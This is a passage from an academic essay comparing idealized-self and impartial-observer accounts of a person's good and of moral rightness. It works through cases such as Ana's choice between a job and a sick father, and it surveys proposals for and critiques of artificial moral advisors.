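People can benefit from such facts without imagining an idealized self. Tad, a second traveller in the same state, happens to want clear liquids, drinks them and perks up. Lonnie drinks his milk and feels worse. Later he notices a 7-Up sign in a shop window, drinks several bottles and wakes up feeling much better. After more trips like this he comes to want such drinks when he is ill abroad, possibly without knowing why. Railton thinks trial and error often brings people's wants closer to their interests, and he expects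 people ordinarily to judge their own interests better than third parties do. But he admits that someone can live a normal life without ever recognising some of his most fundamental interests. Lonnie can learn by trial and error because he gets feedback within hours and can try again on his next trip, whereas Ana will probably decide only once whether to leave a sick father.

### What idealization changes and what it keeps

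Idealization corrects a person's beliefs and reasoning and makes her imagination more vivid. It does not directly alter her temperament, her loves or her projects. If Ana is shy, her idealized self won't recommend a life that would suit only an outgoing person, because a shy person would have to live it.

Loves and projects can still change indirectly. Railton expects people's desires to shift as their beliefs do. If Ana wants the job mainly because she wrongly thinks the employer is honest, her idealized self will have lost interest. The theory doesn't settle in advance whether her love for her father would survive learning that he was a worse parent than she remembers, because that depends on Ana. It also doesn't require her to justify her love to a stranger.

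Informed desires need not be selfish. If Ana knew everything, she might want to stay for her father's sake while recognising that her own life would go worse. If whatever she would want counted as good for her, it would be hard to describe staying as a sacrifice. Sidgwick avoids this problem by leaving out what a man desires benevolently for others. Sobel notes that theories of a person's good have traditionally counted only some of her informed desires, but that it has proved difficult to say which. Theories about a person's reasons can usually count them all. So when Ana asks what she would want if she saw everything clearly, she might learn what is good for her or what she has most reason to do, depending on which of her desires she counts.

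### A good that can move the person

The main argument for basing a person's good on her own responses is that otherwise her good might not appeal to her at all. Railton wrote in "Facts and Values" that whatever is intrinsically valuable for someone must be connected with something that would appeal to him at least a little if he were thinking rationally and knew the facts. He called a conception of someone's good that lacked this connection "intolerably alienated". Fanciullo, in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, describes a woman whose job feels tedious and meaningless, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. Work, family and religion are good for many people, but it would be hard to believe that hers are good for her if nothing connected with them attracts her.

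A person's actual desires would connect her to her good, but they would also make milk good for Lonnie. Informed desires exclude the milk, but Enoch objects that they lose the connection, since what is good for me is supposed to suit me as I am, not an ideal adviser. Sobel replies that nobody need feel alienated from a good thing merely because she didn't know she would like it. Visitors to a town ask locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because any desire formed on their advice would be alien.

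Railton also considers people who doubt their own desires. Someone who wants a job but wonders whether it would be good for her usually suspects that she knows too little or that a few attractive features have captivated her. She would be reassured to learn that, with full information, she would still want herself to want it. If she learned the opposite, she might still want the job, but she would probably feel that the discovery counted against taking it. Railton concedes that this response may be "merely psychological" and not required by reason or logic.

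He does not claim that moral verdicts have such a hold on people. He imagines a knave who agrees that his own attitude is unjust and asks "But what is that to me?" without having misunderstood anything. An impartial observer's disapproval might leave the knave equally unmoved. That may be acceptable for a standard of what is right, but it would be strange for a standard of what is good for the knave.

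How much the argument proves depends on how close the connection has to be. On Dale Dorsey's version, something is good for a person only if she values that very thing in the right way. Fanciullo objects that babies and dogs probably can't value anything in this way, although health is surely good for them. Fanciullo's own version requires only some positive feeling connected with the thing. People who think well-being consists of pleasure can accept this, and so can people who think it consists of objective goods such as friendship. So the argument gives good reason to deny that something could be good for Ana if nothing about it would ever engage her, but it doesn't show that her good consists in what her idealized self would want.

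Bernard Williams made a related argument about reasons in *Internal and external reasons* (1981). On what he calls the internal interpretation, a person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve one of her motives. He counts loyalties, emotional reactions and projects as motives, along with desires, and they need not be selfish. Motives that depend on false beliefs don't count, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Deliberation can also create or remove motives, as when someone imagines concretely what she has been hoping for and stops wanting it.

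An external reason would apply to a person whatever her motives were. In Henry James's story "Owen Wingrave", Owen's family insists that he should join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that if something is a reason, people must be able to act on it, and it must then help explain what they do. The family tradition can't explain anything Owen does until he comes to believe that it gives him a reason, and coming to believe this would give him a new motive. His family has to say that he would acquire this motive if he deliberated correctly. But if he could reach it from motives he already has, he had an internal reason all along, and if he couldn't, Williams doesn't see what Owen would be deliberating from.

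An opponent could reply that Owen might come to see the point of military honour the way people come to appreciate difficult music, without working it out from anything they wanted before. Williams would presumably ask why this counts as reasoning and not just a change in Owen. The challenge is fair, but it doesn't prove that nobody can meet it.

Williams is discussing reasons, whereas Railton is discussing a person's good. Williams also demands less of the deliberator, who, as Sobel points out, has to avoid false beliefs but doesn't need full information. Still, both would deny that a family tradition could settle what Ana should do for her own sake if nothing she cares about, even after careful reflection, gave it any weight. Williams accepts the uncomfortable consequence that someone who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if he has no interest in his health and neither correcting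 his beliefs nor further deliberation would change this. He adds that we can rarely know this about anybody.

### Velleman's and Zhuang's objections

David Velleman criticised Brandt in "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'" (1988). Sobel groups it with articles by other critics, himself included, who did not see how anyone could perfectly forecast every life open to her. Brandt's word "vivid" raises one such problem, because a fact can be presented vividly in more than one way. Ana could learn what her father's evenings would be like from his diary, a film or a single remark he makes on the telephone. All of these could be accurate, yet the film might leave her wanting to stay while the diary did not. The facts alone would then not determine which of her desires are rational, or therefore what is good for her.

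Sobel doubts that full information is coherent, because a person who had experienced many first kisses could no longer experience one as someone who had never kissed anyone. Others doubt that a person who knew so much would still be Ana in any sense that gave her wishes authority over Ana's life.

A defender can reply to the vividness problem that the information is meant to convey what each option would really be like. This rules out both a film edited to make Ana cry and a table of visiting hours. Railton points out that we are already fairly confident about how small changes in belief would affect people's desires. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief could consist of many small ones, although Railton admits that this helps only if the order in which someone learns things makes no difference in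 the end.

The order hardly matters for Lonnie, since almost any honest account of dehydration would lead him to clear liquids. It might matter for Ana. If equally faithful presentations would leave her wanting different things, a defender of the standard may have to say that neither option is better for her. Railton allows that several alternatives can be equally good for someone. But people are most likely to ask for advice about close choices, so it is a weakness if the standard gives them no further guidance.

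In *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, Zhuang (2025) asks how natural facts could settle what is good for someone for its own sake. Lonnie's case makes this look easy, because clear liquids are only a means to health, and most people want to be healthy. Zhuang's character David, like Lonnie, is miserable in a foreign country. He wants to turn on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose listening to music is intrinsically good for David, so that his idealized self would want him to want to go. Zhuang asks how we could know this.

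Zhuang argues that if we could not know it, the account depends on an unexplained personal desire and comes close to the circular claim that what is good for David is whatever he thinks is good for him. We might know it because David is already a music fan, but then his good would depend on his present state of mind, so it would not be the independent fact that Railton wanted. This answer would also leave out people who have never heard music but would love it. Or we might know that David would become a fan if he were fully informed. But the actual David may have no feeling for music, and Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that a festival he doesn't enjoy could be good for him.

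Railton can answer most of this. There can be a fact about what David's idealized self would want even if nobody else can discover it. Zhuang anticipates this reply and says that the desire would still be unexplained. But David's hearing, temperament and history may explain it even if nobody knows how, and the definition isn't circular, because wanting something is not the same as judging it good. Railton can also allow David's interests to depend on his psychology, as long as they don't depend on what anyone thinks they are. Someone's weight is likewise an objective fact even though it depends partly on his past choices.

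The festival that David doesn't enjoy is a harder case. His idealized self has to consider what he would want in the actual David's place, not what an informed music lover would like. If the actual David would only be bored, his idealized self will know that and probably won't want him to go. But suppose that David would be bored at his first ten concerts and then love music for the rest of his life. His idealized self might want him to go, and David could ask why the pleasures of a person he has not yet become should matter to him tonight. Sidgwick would answer that rational conduct requires an equal regard for all the moments of one's experience. Railton's theory has no such requirement, so Railton can say only that David would probably feel differently if he took in all the facts.

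Zhuang's question about knowledge also remains a problem for anyone who gives advice. Zhuang argues that we can guess what Lonnie-Plus would want only because we share Lonnie's interest in being healthy. A stranger advising Ana can make similar guesses about sleep, money and loneliness. But the stranger has no such basis for guessing how much eating with her father on Sundays matters to her, and would have to ask.

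## Views that keep both standards

A stranger could learn from Ana what her idealized self would want for her and still not know whether it would be wrong for her to leave her father. Railton accepted this and used another standard for moral rightness, one much closer to Smith's and Firth's. Brandt also gave separate accounts of the good and the right. Railton and Brandt did most to develop the idealized self, and neither meant it to replace an impartial judge.

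### One standard for the good, another for the right

Railton argues that moral assessment is distinctive in that it mostly concerns conduct affecting several people's interests, doesn't automatically favor the strongest party, and uses criteria that don't single out any particular person. He concludes that moral norms reflect what is rational from "a social point of view". On his account, an act is right to the extent that we would rationally approve of it if we had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone it might affect.

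He means the interests that people's idealized selves would identify. To judge Ana's choice, we would work out what her idealized self would want for her and what her father's would want for him, do the same for the strangers, and then weigh the results impartially. If her father wrongly insists that he will manage perfectly well alone, we would count his real interest in company despite what he says.

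The weighing requires comparing people's interests, and Railton doesn't assume a common unit such as happiness. He imagines asking whether having one interest satisfied if I were A would matter more to me than having another satisfied if I were B, and he assumes that well-informed people would give fairly stable answers. He admits this is a strong assumption. It seems safe if Ana's father would be dying alone and the strangers would save a few minutes a week, but much less safe in closer cases, including Ana's.

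What is right may not be good for the person who has to do it. Railton says it could be true that he ought to be more generous even if generosity served neither his present aims nor his real interests. He might then have no reason to do what he ought to do. He compares this to logic. A man who has mixed up his memories of two old acquaintances may hold contradictory beliefs about one of them. The contradiction is a logical error, but he may have no reason to look for it. The comparison shows that a standard can apply to someone who has no reason to care about it. It is less reassuring about morality, because the mixed-up memories hurt nobody.

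Railton thinks societies can learn what is right somewhat as Lonnie learned what to drink. An arrangement that discounts a group's interests tends to cause discontent, even if everyone believes it is just, and the discontent pushes people to change it. He mentions the movements for voting rights and collective bargaining, but admits that slavery in the New World began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. If the custom in Ana's town that daughters stay at home grew up when daughters had no say, she has some reason to distrust it, but she still has to decide what to do about her own father.

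In *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, Brandt asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. Fully rational people are those whose desires have been through cognitive psychotherapy. An act is wrong if the code they would support prohibits it. A code consists largely of motives: people who share it are reluctant to do certain things, feel guilty if they do them, and disapprove of others who do. For Ana, the question is then whether rational people would want grown children to feel bound to stay with a sick parent. They might well want some such rule, since most of them expect to grow old, but not a very strict one, since most of them also have parents and would be bound by it themselves.

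Brandt doesn't require his rational people to be impartial. They may care mainly about themselves, but they have to choose one code for everybody, which limits how far they can favour themselves. The weakness is that they may not agree on a code. Cognitive psychotherapy doesn't make anyone benevolent, so a kind person and a selfish one could both complete it and support different codes. Firth had a similar problem, because ideal observers with different temperaments might disagree.

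### Two principles that reason cannot rank

Sidgwick thought that reason supports both self-interest and impartial benevolence. His former pupil E. E. Constance Jones set out this doctrine in a 1917 essay, "Practical Dualism", which appears in the Aristotelian Society's *Methods in Ethics* (2015). Its two principles are that a person should seek her own good on the whole, resisting impulses that would lead her away from it, and that she should seek other people's good no less than her own. Jones quotes Sidgwick as saying that someone can find benevolence self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end, as Sidgwick said he did himself.

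Suppose Ana would be miserable in the other city but would do an enormous amount of good there. She should stay if she follows self-interest and go if she follows benevolence. Sidgwick could not prove that self-interest and benevolence always coincide in the end, as they might if God rewarded the benevolent. If they don't, practical reason is "divided against itself" in cases like this, and whichever non-rational impulse is stronger decides the matter. Skorupski (*Three Methods and a Dualism*) thinks philosophers are still unsure how morality, self-interest and an impartial theory of the good are related.

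Jones tried to bring the principles closer together. She argued that I never experience anyone's happiness but my own, so I can believe that yours is worth having only because I know that mine is. She concluded that benevolence already includes self-love. Brad Hooker, commenting on the essay in the same Aristotelian Society volume, thinks this is undeniable on one reading and implausible on others. An impartial person surely counts her own happiness along with everyone else's. But that makes Ana's happiness one among thousands, whereas the principle of self-interest lets her put it first.

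Jones also suggested that good government can make the conflict rarer by arranging for people to benefit from doing what is good for everyone. Railton ends with a similar hope. If Ana's town had an excellent home-care service, her choice would be easier, although she still wouldn't know which principle ranks higher.

### Classifying the question first

These philosophers use each standard for a different kind of question, which suggests a policy for advisers, though none of them was writing one. According to this classify-first view, an answerer must decide what kind of should-question it faces before choosing a standard. It should consult Ana's idealized self if she wants to know what would be good for her, and take an impartial standpoint if she wants to know what is right.

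The main argument is that "You should go" can be a correct answer to one of these questions and a wrong answer to the other. An adviser who hasn't decided which question he is answering can't check his answer, however much he knows about Ana.

The view also explains why each standard looks bad when people use it to answer the wrong question. An impartial observer cares no more about Ana than about anyone else, which is odd in a careers adviser but a virtue in a judge of what she owes her father. An idealized self might want something nasty. Railton accepts that some people may be made in such a way that they need unappealing things to flourish, and he would rather call those things immoral than deny that they could be good for anyone. Keeping the questions apart lets us say that a wrong act benefited the person who did it, or that a right one left her much worse off.

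Ana also needs to know which question her adviser has answered. If he says only that she should stay, he may mean either that she would be happier at home or that leaving would wrong her father. She might be willing to risk her happiness for the job but not to wrong her father.

The most defensible version of the view lets an adviser infer from context which question Ana is asking, ask her when the context is unclear, and answer both questions separately when she seems to mean both. He can also stay neutral about whether there is an overall ought. If Sidgwick is right that nothing ranks the two principles, separate answers are all that anyone can honestly give her. If something does rank them, the adviser still needs both answers before he can combine them. Critics object that people who ask what to do often want one verdict.

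### An advisor built from both

Other writers combine the two standards in a single advisor. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, describe software that would have many of the traits of Firth's observer but judge by the user's own values. In one of their examples, a person wants to recycle an empty cup and doesn't know which bin to use. She has a clear principle but lacks the time and information to apply it. They think many moral failures are like this, while others occur because bias distorts people's judgement or because people don't do what they know they ought to do.

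Few people could give a computer a complete moral theory. The software would therefore prompt the user to say what she considers appropriate in various circumstances, store her answers and work out a set of rules from them. If she were looking for a restaurant, it might offer criteria such as animal welfare and fair trade, then save her choice. A person who simply wants to be a good Catholic could pick a version that Catholic experts had set up. The software could also rank options by how well they met the user's standards.

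This advisor would meet Firth's requirement of consistency by giving the same advice whenever the criteria and the relevant facts were the same. It would also be dispassionate, which Giubilini and Savulescu take to mean that emotions, including love and compassion, don't affect it at all. They attribute this to Firth, although his observer had feelings. Their advisor would not be omniscient, because a working system has to select which facts to gather. The user's values would guide the selection. The advisor would not be a normal human being either, though they point out that its user would be.

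The largest change is that Giubilini and Savulescu give up Firth's absolutism. Each piece of advice has the form "If these are your principles, then you ought to do this," so two people with different principles could get different advice in the same situation.

Like Firth's observer, the advisor would give no special weight to any particular person "unless specifically instructed to do so". Giubilini and Savulescu don't think such an instruction would make the advisor any less ideal. The advisor would just be doing something that some definitions of morality don't count as moral. But this exception is bigger than it sounds, because most people would want their children or parents to come first. The advisor would then be disinterested mainly towards people the user doesn't know.

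Software that followed any principle a user gave it would serve a cruel user as well as a kind one, so Giubilini and Savulescu add "moral filters". These are basic limits that a panel of moral experts would choose, such as never advising anyone to kill or steal. They grant that stealing can be justified, for instance to save someone from starving, but consider such cases rare and leave them to the user. They compare the filters to the way liberal societies protect life and require tolerance whatever their members believe. In *Artificial Moral Advisors* (2022), Liu, Moore and colleagues reply that simple limits cause problems quite often. A ban on racial discrimination, for example, could block a user who wants to support minority-owned businesses.

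Giubilini and Savulescu reject relativism, and describe starting from the user's values as "a practical first step towards non-relativism". The advisor would show people the full consequences of their principles, suggest other values, and perhaps tell them what admired people had done in similar situations. A user who wanted to be as altruistic as a strict utilitarian might learn that she should give away most of her income. She could then give much more than before or decide that utilitarianism is too demanding, and either way she would have thought harder about her principles. But two users could both do this and end up further apart, so Giubilini and Savulescu need an argument for their hope that users would move towards objective moral truths, and they don't give one.

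### Ana consults the advisor

Suppose the software asks Ana whether people owe more to a parent than to strangers. She answers that they owe a good deal more, though not everything. The software follows this as an instruction to favour her father. It finds out how quickly illnesses like his progress, what care is available nearby and how many people the new post would help. It first suggests that she ask the employer to let her start in six months, and then that she go now and come home every other weekend. These suggestions would be useful, especially if she hadn't thought of asking for a delay. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that users could share the software with people close to them, so her father could record that he would hate to be the reason she stayed.

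But the software's advice depended heavily on its first question. If it had asked only how much Ana cares about reducing suffering, she would have given no instruction about her father, and it might have told her to leave at once. Because the software asks for moral criteria, it may also give her own happiness no weight unless she thinks to mention it. So whoever wrote the set-up questions has already done much of the classifying.

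The advisor differs from Railton's idealized self in taking Ana's principles more or less as she states them. If she says she owes her father everything, because he told her so throughout her childhood, the advisor will work out what follows from that. Seeing the consequences may make her reconsider, but the advisor won't try to work out what she would believe if she knew more.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) proposes a system that would make this sort of correction. Its example is a transplant surgeon who is woken at 3 a.m. and has a few minutes to decide which patient should get a kidney. The method begins with surveys about which facts about patients should and should not matter. Participants then choose between two patients in cases where the relevant facts conflict, because people are better at naming what matters than at saying how much it matters.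 An AI trained on the surgeon's choices in hundreds of these cases would predict what she would choose if she were not ignorant, confused or biased. To estimate the effect of ignorance, the researchers would vary how much they told participants and compare the choices.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that the judgements of idealized people are evidence of what is right but don't make it right. Their AI is therefore a method, not a standard of correctness. If its answer differed from the surgeon's, she would have a reason to stop and think, or to ask an ethics committee if there was time.

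They count favouritism towards oneself, one's family and one's friends as a kind of bias. This makes sense for a surgeon who likes one of her patients. But if a programmer corrected for it in Ana's case, the correction would remove her main reason for staying before the AI had weighed anything. The programmer could ask people whether being someone's daughter should matter, and many would say yes. Somebody would then have to decide whether those answers express a value or a bias, and an impartial observer and Ana's idealized self might decide differently.

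### Critics of the artificial advisor

Liu and colleagues argue that Giubilini and Savulescu's design wrongly assumes that each user has a stable set of moral values to enter. Psychological research suggests that people work out their values as they need them, and that the wording of a question, recent experience and the available options all affect the result. Someone's views about racial justice might change after they watch the video of George Floyd's murder, but the advisor would keep using the old ones. Ana might describe her duties differently after Sunday lunch with her father than after a dull Monday at work.

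One could reply that people need an advisor precisely because they are inconsistent. Liu and colleagues answer that some of this inconsistency is useful, because different things matter in different situations. That seems right, but some of it is just mood. On Sunday Ana may notice something about her father that she forgets by Monday, or she may only be feeling sentimental, and software that stores her answers can't distinguish the two.

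A more damaging objection is that people tend to accept advice they already agree with. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement when it fitted their political and moral views. If users ignore unwelcome advice, it won't make them reconsider anything. Worse, a system that learned from what users accepted might stop giving them unwelcome advice and become what they call "self-reinforcing cheerleading".

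They also recall Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who can't decide whether to go to war or stay with his mother, who lives only for him. If he asks a priest, he has a good idea what that priest will say, so by choosing the priest he has partly chosen the answer. Ana would do the same by choosing a Catholic or a utilitarian version of the software. She therefore remains responsible for what she does, but the advice can still be useful, since people can learn a lot from a priest whose general outlook they already knew.

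Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, are more worried about users who obey. They distinguish deferring to someone from being inspired by them. If you tell a friend that it is raining, she has to trust you, but if you point at the window, she can see for herself. They want artificial advisers to help users see for themselves what is right or wrong. Users who merely accept that an act is wrong may not understand why, and so may not know what to do in a slightly different case. They also get no practice in moral judgement, so if the software stops working, they will be no better at it than before, and possibly worse.

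Landes and colleagues think Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would encourage this kind of obedience, because users may feel they have done their moral thinking once they have entered their values. They prefer Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's idea of a Socratic adviser, which would ask people why they believe something, what they mean by a word, or whether they have noticed that two of their claims conflict. They also favour iSAGE, a language model proposed by Giubilini, Voinea and others that would learn a user's ethical views and past decisions and help her reflect on them.

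The criticism is a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, who do want surprising advice to make people rethink their principles. But people can easily obey a ranked list of options without rethinking anything. On the other hand, Ana may have to answer the employer by Friday, and an adviser that only asked questions could help her understand her problem better but still leave her undecided.

An adviser that only asks Ana questions doesn't avoid the choice of standard either, because its questions could still strongly influence her decision. "What would you think if another woman left her father?" leads her towards an impartial observer's view, and "What would you miss most?" leads her towards her own. Landes and colleagues themselves note that a pointed question, such as whether you are sure you want the steak, can work as an instruction.

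### Someone who cares for Ana

Stephen Darwall proposed a different imagined judge in *Welfare and Rational Care* (2002). On this account, something is good for a person if someone who cares for her should want it for her sake. This judge is concerned for one particular person, and so is not impartial in Firth's sense. The judge can be someone other than the asker, but Ana can also take the role herself by asking what she should want for herself out of care for herself.

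Darwall's proposal handles sacrifice more easily than theories that define Ana's good by her informed desires. It needs no special rule to exclude her wish to stay for her father's sake, because a friend, so far as he cares for her, has no reason to want her to give up a better life. The proposal also helps with people who despise themselves and think they deserve nothing. Such a person might want very little for himself even with all the facts, but anyone who cared about him should still want him to recover.

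The definition may be circular, because caring for someone may just mean wanting what is good for her. Darwall answers that we can recognise care, such as the concern people feel for a child who is about to fall, without already having an idea of a person's good. This seems plausible, but the word "should" is a bigger problem. Ana's aunt may love her and want her to keep a safe job near home. The definition depends on what the aunt *should* want, and we can't work that out just from knowing that she cares. Railton tried to explain a person's good without relying on any unexplained "should", and Darwall gives up that aim.

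Darwall also distinguishes caring for people from respecting them. A friend may be right that the new job would be best for Ana, but respect may still require him to let her turn it down. His concern for her also doesn't settle what she owes her father. If Ana's brother loves them both, he may want her to go for her own sake and to stay for their father's, and he will need some other standard to decide what to tell her.

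## Careers and other choices about one's own life

In "Brandt's Definition of 'Good'", Velleman describes Brandt's example of a Harvard professor considering a post in Los Angeles. Suppose the professor has no family to consider, either university could easily replace him, and his students would learn as much in one place as in the other. He likes his colleagues, hates the winters and has never lived anywhere that required a car. Should he take the post?

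The professor's idealized self could help him a great deal. He would know how the commute feels in its second year, and how often those colleagues will really come to dinner over the next decade. He would also know which of the professor's likes and dislikes would survive the facts, as Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy tests. Since the idealized self keeps the professor's tastes, the answer might be Los Angeles for this professor and Harvard for a colleague with different tastes.

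Firth's impartial observer knows all this too, but has no particular interest in this professor. If neither life harms anyone, the observer may not approve of one more than the other, so we can conclude at most that both are permissible, which the professor presumably already knew.

An observer who wants people in general to be happy, as Campbell's does, would be more useful. He would prefer whichever city made the professor happier, because the choice affects nobody else's happiness. But the observer would first have to know what is good for the professor, and if Railton is right, that is whatever the professor's idealized self would want for him. So when a choice affects only the asker, an impartial observer will probably either be indifferent or agree with the idealized self.

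The impartial observer and the idealized self can disagree when a choice affects other people. Suppose a professor would be slightly happier at Harvard, but nobody else in Los Angeles can teach his subject and hundreds of students there would benefit. An observer who adds up everyone's benefits will prefer Los Angeles. The professor may protest that he was asking where to live, not where he would be most useful. That is a fair reply if he was asking only about his own interests, but he can't dismiss the students so easily if he wanted to know what to do all things considered.

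### Ana and Ben in numbers

Ana's choice affects more people than the professor's. Suppose we can measure welfare on a single scale, and that going would raise Ana's by 4, lower her father's by 6 and raise the strangers' by 5 in total. Ana's gain of 4 already accounts for her worrying about him and missing their Sundays together. Ben has the same offer, an equally ill father and the same figures, but he and his father have never been close.

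To get a verdict, we multiply each change by a weight and add the results. A positive total favours going.

| Whose weights | Asker (+4) | Father (−6) | Strangers (+5) | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1 | 1 | 1 | +3 | Go |
| Only the asker's own good counts | 1 | 0 | 0 | +4 | Go |
| Ana's idealized self | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | −1.5 | Stay |
| Ben's idealized self | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | +3.3 | Go |

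The weights in the last two rows describe how much Ana and Ben would care about each party if they knew everything, not how much they ought to care. The first row represents only an impartial observer who adds up welfare, like Hutcheson's spectator but unlike Smith's.

The idealized self's answer depends on who is asking. Ana and Ben face the same facts and get opposite answers because she loves her father more than he loves his. With the other weights fixed, Ana's total changes sign when her father's weight is 0.75, so an adviser needs to know only whether she would count her father's welfare for more than three quarters as much as her own.

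This variation seems right if Ana and Ben are asking how to live, since each will have to live with the result. It is harder to accept if they are asking whether leaving would be wrong, because Ben's indifference would then excuse him. Whether he owes his father more than he feels is a question about family loyalty that the figures can't settle.

The table also shows that what Ana's idealized self wants, all things considered, may differ from what is good for Ana. Going would be better for her by 4, and equal weights also favour it, but her idealized self would want her to stay and give up that benefit.

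### The problem of self-sacrifice

This description of Ana assumes that something can be worse for her even though she would want it with full information. Some theories of well-being rule this out because they define a person's good as whatever she would most want with full information. On those theories, Ana gives up nothing by staying, and the +4 in the table must be a mistake.

Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, raised a problem for a view that Brandt had published in 1972 and no longer held. On that view, what a fully informed person most wants to do is what is best for him. An act of self-sacrifice has to be voluntary, and the person has to know that another option would be better for him. But Overvold assumes that people voluntarily do only what they most want to do. If they are also fully informed, whatever they voluntarily do is best for them,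 so nobody can knowingly sacrifice himself, however noble his motives.

Overvold's example is a father who wants, more than anything else, to send his four sons to an expensive college. His only real asset is a life insurance policy, so he gives up his life for the payout, and his sons do very well. Heathwood adds in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011) that the father knew he would have had a long and satisfying life if he had lived, though he would sometimes have felt guilty. He plainly gave up a great deal. Yet he was fully informed and still preferred the shorter life, so the theory counts it as better for him.

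Brandt accepted the criticism and agreed that a person must have some desires that it is not in his interest to satisfy, but it has been difficult to say which ones.

Overvold proposed counting only a person's desires for things that could not happen unless that person existed at the time. Ana's wish to be good at the new job counts, because she has to exist to be good at it. Her wish that her father be comfortable doesn't, because he could be comfortable after her death. So the job can be best for her even though she most wants to stay.

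This restriction admits too many desires. Ana may want to look after her father herself, which she can't do without existing. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, makes a similar point about someone who wants to help a friend learn to ride a bike and buys the bike at considerable cost. The desire is partly about the buyer, but it would be odd to say that satisfying it benefits him as much as satisfying any equally strong desire about his own life.

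The restriction also leaves too much out. As Heathwood points out, if what I most want tonight is for my team to win, and it does, then surely things have gone well for me in at least one respect, even though the team could have won without me. In *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, Brandt (1991) eventually called Overvold's restriction counterintuitive and rejected the idea that a person's good consists in getting what she wants. One of his reasons was that we don't think an event is worthwhile for someone who doesn't like it when it comes. Another was that the theory can't be sensibly applied to people whose desires change.

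Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, suggests sorting desires by the person for whose sake we have them. Imagine a woman who is up for an award and accuses her father of wanting her to win it for his own sake rather than hers. The two desires would be for the same event and could be equally strong, but the accusation still makes sense. Barrett concludes that only what people want for their own sake is good for them. Ana wants her father to have company for his sake, so satisfying that desire doesn't make her better off. But she may want their Sunday lunches partly for her own sake, in which case losing them would be bad for her.

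This looks circular, since wanting something for my own sake may just be wanting it because it is good for me. Barrett replies that a parent could admit a grown child is thriving on a life of villainy and still want the child to become a better person, for the child's sake, even if the child would be somewhat worse off. If that makes sense, wanting something for someone's sake is not the same as thinking it would benefit them. The proposal seems to give the right answer about Ana, but it would be hard to apply, because she may have no idea how much of her wish to stay is for her own sake.

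Heathwood thinks no restriction is necessary, because we should judge each life by how well it would satisfy the desires a person would have while living it, not by which whole life she prefers when she chooses. In the other city, Ana would want things she doesn't want now, such as the next promotion or an evening with friends she hasn't met yet, and she would get many of them. That life could contain more satisfaction than the one at home, although today she would rather stay.

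Even if she vividly understood this, she might not want to go. People can know that a trip to the dentist will satisfy more of their desires in the long run and still not want to go. Kind people are another exception. Heathwood imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan either a decadent life that she would enjoy while everyone else was miserable, or a life of toil while everyone else flourished. She chooses the second, though she knows that the first would give her more of what she would want.

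Alice's case is harder. She badly wants to go dancing with her friends on Friday but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it right. She stays all evening, so presumably she wants to be there more than at the disco, and she may therefore seem to get more of what she wants and sacrifice nothing. Heathwood answers that we have to consider the desires she would have had at the disco. She would have wanted to be dancing with a particular partner to a particular song, and she doesn't have those desires while she is serving soup.

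This works, but it has a drawback. Sidgwick worried about the man who lives like a contented pig and never regrets it, and Heathwood's method counts in full every desire that man satisfies. If moving away made Ana stop caring about her father, it would also remove the desires that his loneliness might have frustrated, and her score would improve. Her idealized self, looking at both lives today, could at least object to becoming someone who doesn't care about him.

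Mariqueo-Russell questions a different assumption, that desires always move people in proportion to their strength. Perhaps someone who sacrifices herself sometimes acts on the weaker desire. Ana might want the job more than she wants to stay, but stay out of guilt. This probably describes many people who turn down jobs for their parents' sake. It doesn't describe Ana in the table, where her stronger desire is to stay, and Mariqueo-Russell accepts that some cases need another explanation.

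This affects the wording of advice. "What would be best for you?" and "What would you want if you saw everything clearly?" are nearly the same question in the professor's case, but Ana could truthfully answer "going" to the first and "staying" to the second.

### How far an asker may favour herself

Giving everyone's interests equal weight happens to suit Ana's career, but it can demand large sacrifices in other people's. According to consequentialism, an act is permissible only if no alternative would have better consequences. Kagan (1984) observes in *Does consequentialism demand too much?* that this puts no limit on the sacrifices morality can require. The professor would have to move to Los Angeles if the students gained even slightly more than he lost, and he would then have to ask whether he should be doing something more useful than teaching.

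Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, first published in 1982, contains a well-known attempt to soften this. Scheffler would let each person give her own interests a certain amount of extra weight. She may choose an option that is worse overall, provided that the shortfall is not too large compared with what the better option would cost her. If we call the extra weight M, the rule is:

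*Declining is permissible if (how much worse the outcome is overall) ≤ M × (what accepting would cost the asker).*

Suppose that accepting a job would make the asker 3 units worse off and other people 12 units better off, for a net gain of 9. She may decline if 9 ≤ 3M, which means M is at least 3, and must accept if M is lower. Scheffler doesn't give M a value, and leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, however much others would gain.

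A simpler rule would have people do what is best half the time and whatever they like the other half. Scheffler rejects this because it would split each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and would let the egoist do anything. Another rule would require only a reasonable share of the good one could do, such as two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that this ignores how much people would have to sacrifice. Someone could refuse to do more good even if it took only pushing a different button, while someone else might have to give up her life because that was the only way to do two thirds of the good available. Scheffler's rule depends on how much a person would have to give up to do what is better, which is what people usually mention when they complain that morality is too demanding.

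The rule permits self-interest without requiring it. Someone who takes the job for everyone else's sake does nothing wrong and deserves some admiration. Scheffler also suggests that people may lose this permission by making promises. If the professor had already signed a contract with Los Angeles, he couldn't back out just because he had started to dread the traffic.

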